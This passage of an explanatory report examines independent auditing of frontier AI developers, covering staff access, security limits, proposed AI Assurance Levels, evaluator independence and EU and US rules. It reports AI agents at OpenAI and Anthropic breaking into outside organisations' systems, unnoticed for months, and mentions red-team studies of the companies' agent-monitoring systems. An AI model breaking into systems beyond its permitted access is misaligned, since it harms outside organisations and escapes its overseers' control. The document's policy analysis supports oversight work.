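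Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. An evaluator that relies on frank conversations with staff will learn less if they think they could lose their jobs for talking. METR proposed in October that developers should allow private interviews with staff and be open about redactions and limits on access.

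The ban on legally privileged material could matter more in future. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over what he describes as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A company that expects lawsuits has reason to investigate incidents through its lawyers, which may make the results privileged. Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes privileged material, although incidents are among the things METR most needs to examine.

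### Security, time and scarce experts

Developers have a legitimate reason to limit access, because every additional outsider who can see a secret could leak it or lose it to a hacker. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

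Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This is common in other industries. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could analyse the material and give the auditors a summary. That helps only if the auditors have good grounds to trust the AI system, and the audit may be needed because nobody knows how far to trust the developer's models.

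Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access and information. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers afterwards spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

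Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says the comparison works against the company. He argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", whereas large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

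A very small team can find real faults, although Krell is right about auditing a whole company. In March 2026, METR published the results of a study in which one employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. In October, it published a similar study of OpenAI's system by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Both studies found new weaknesses, but teams that small can't rule out other problems.

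Expert evaluators are also scarce. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a system that assigned evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, would have few others to choose from.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a more demanding system they call frontier AI auditing. Outside experts with deep access to confidential information would check a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with agreed standards. They would examine the whole company, because an unreleased model can still do harm if the company uses it internally or someone steals it.

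Audits would come in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors would rely more on what the company tells them and could mainly judge a particular system.

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
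- AAL-3 demands still more checking and isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4 isn't feasible yet either. It would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company.

Today's assurance is modest by the standard of these levels. Even a company that passed an AAL-2 audit could have misled its auditors about something important. AAL-2 might be enough for an honest but overworked developer, since the auditors would mostly be looking for mistakes. The hospital's contractor in the earlier examples would need AAL-4, because it profits from hiding what it knows.

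Each finding would include its assumptions and expire when they no longer held. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after major releases or incidents.

Under the proposal, auditors must be "free from commercial or political influence". Taken literally, this would exclude a firm that also sold the developer advice or helped it build models. The specific safeguards are less strict. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people who moved between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before starting certain work. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. A firm could meet all these requirements and still sell the developer advice, as long as it disclosed this. Brundage and colleagues also want a supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees the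 auditors of US public companies, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

The paper acknowledges that if only some developers took part, the careful ones would bear the cost and the public would still be exposed to the careless ones. Its contributors, who don't all endorse every claim in it, include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, all of which could gain from a larger market for audits. The proposal would require an auditor to disclose this kind of interest, though the interest is no reason to reject the proposal.

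### Control over the means of testing

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, published in November 2026, focuses on who controls the things an evaluation needs, such as computing power, data, money and access to the model. An independent evaluator must be able to use its own judgement and publish without undue influence, to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. An organisation that is free to publish could still fail this test if somebody else can cut off its access.

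The paper's framework, PAAI, stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. It divides power into the authority to decide what an evaluation tests and how, and control over the resources the evaluation runs on. Evaluators often have one without the other. Across twelve African evaluation projects, the paper finds that evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the resources had partial independence at most. More access can therefore make an evaluator more dependent if the provider can change the terms of that access.

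Rich countries' institutes face a similar division. In three joint tests by an international network of government institutes, the institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute started by labelling data and later designed test tasks about fraud and phishing, but the published records don't show it running a model. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed.

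Under the framework, a donor's grant is the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasts, but free credits from an AI company are only partly the evaluator's, because the company can withdraw them. On that basis, METR controls its budget and the design of its studies, but Anthropic controls the models, the computers and the office. METR would therefore have partial independence at best, however honest both sides are. Large donations let METR walk away from an unacceptable agreement without going bankrupt, which an evaluator that depends on fees might be unable to do, but METR can't study an unreleased model after walking away.

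### Legal duties and the White House accord

The law could solve this problem by requiring developers to give evaluators access. The European Union has taken steps towards this. Its AI Act requires certain general-purpose models to be evaluated, and its code of practice for their developers calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify what this means. A developer might consider it appropriate to let evaluators question the finished model, while the evaluators might want its training data and versions without safeguards.

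The European AI Office also pays METR for technical help with assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. The contract gives METR a small income besides donations, but METR now advises a regulator while working inside companies that the regulator supervises. This could make the regulator better informed, but it again shows how few experts there are.

The main commitment in the United States is voluntary. At the White House in September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large technology companies signed an accord that encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company that broke this promise would embarrass itself but wouldn't break the law. Under this wording, each company decides who counts as independent, which would allow it to appoint a firm that also sells it advice or builds part of its systems. OpenAI says its four agreements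 support its commitments under the accord, although it chose the evaluators and approves much of what they can see.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the bill and describe it as a bipartisan proposal to license "independent verification organizations", which would judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield expect licensing to create a market for this work and to move some of the expertise out of the AI companies. Insurers, which currently lack trusted assessments, might then start to cover the risks.

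Their main argument is that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic's case supports this only in part. The company discovered that its models had broken into three outside organisations only when it reviewed its records months later. A duty to disclose wouldn't have helped before then, because Anthropic didn't know about the break-ins. To find them sooner, an outside verifier would have needed access to those records and enough people to search them.

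Freedman and Hadfield don't discuss who would choose and pay the verifier, or whether it could also sell the developer advice. A licence would guarantee a minimum standard, but if developers could pick any licensed organisation, they could still choose the most lenient one.
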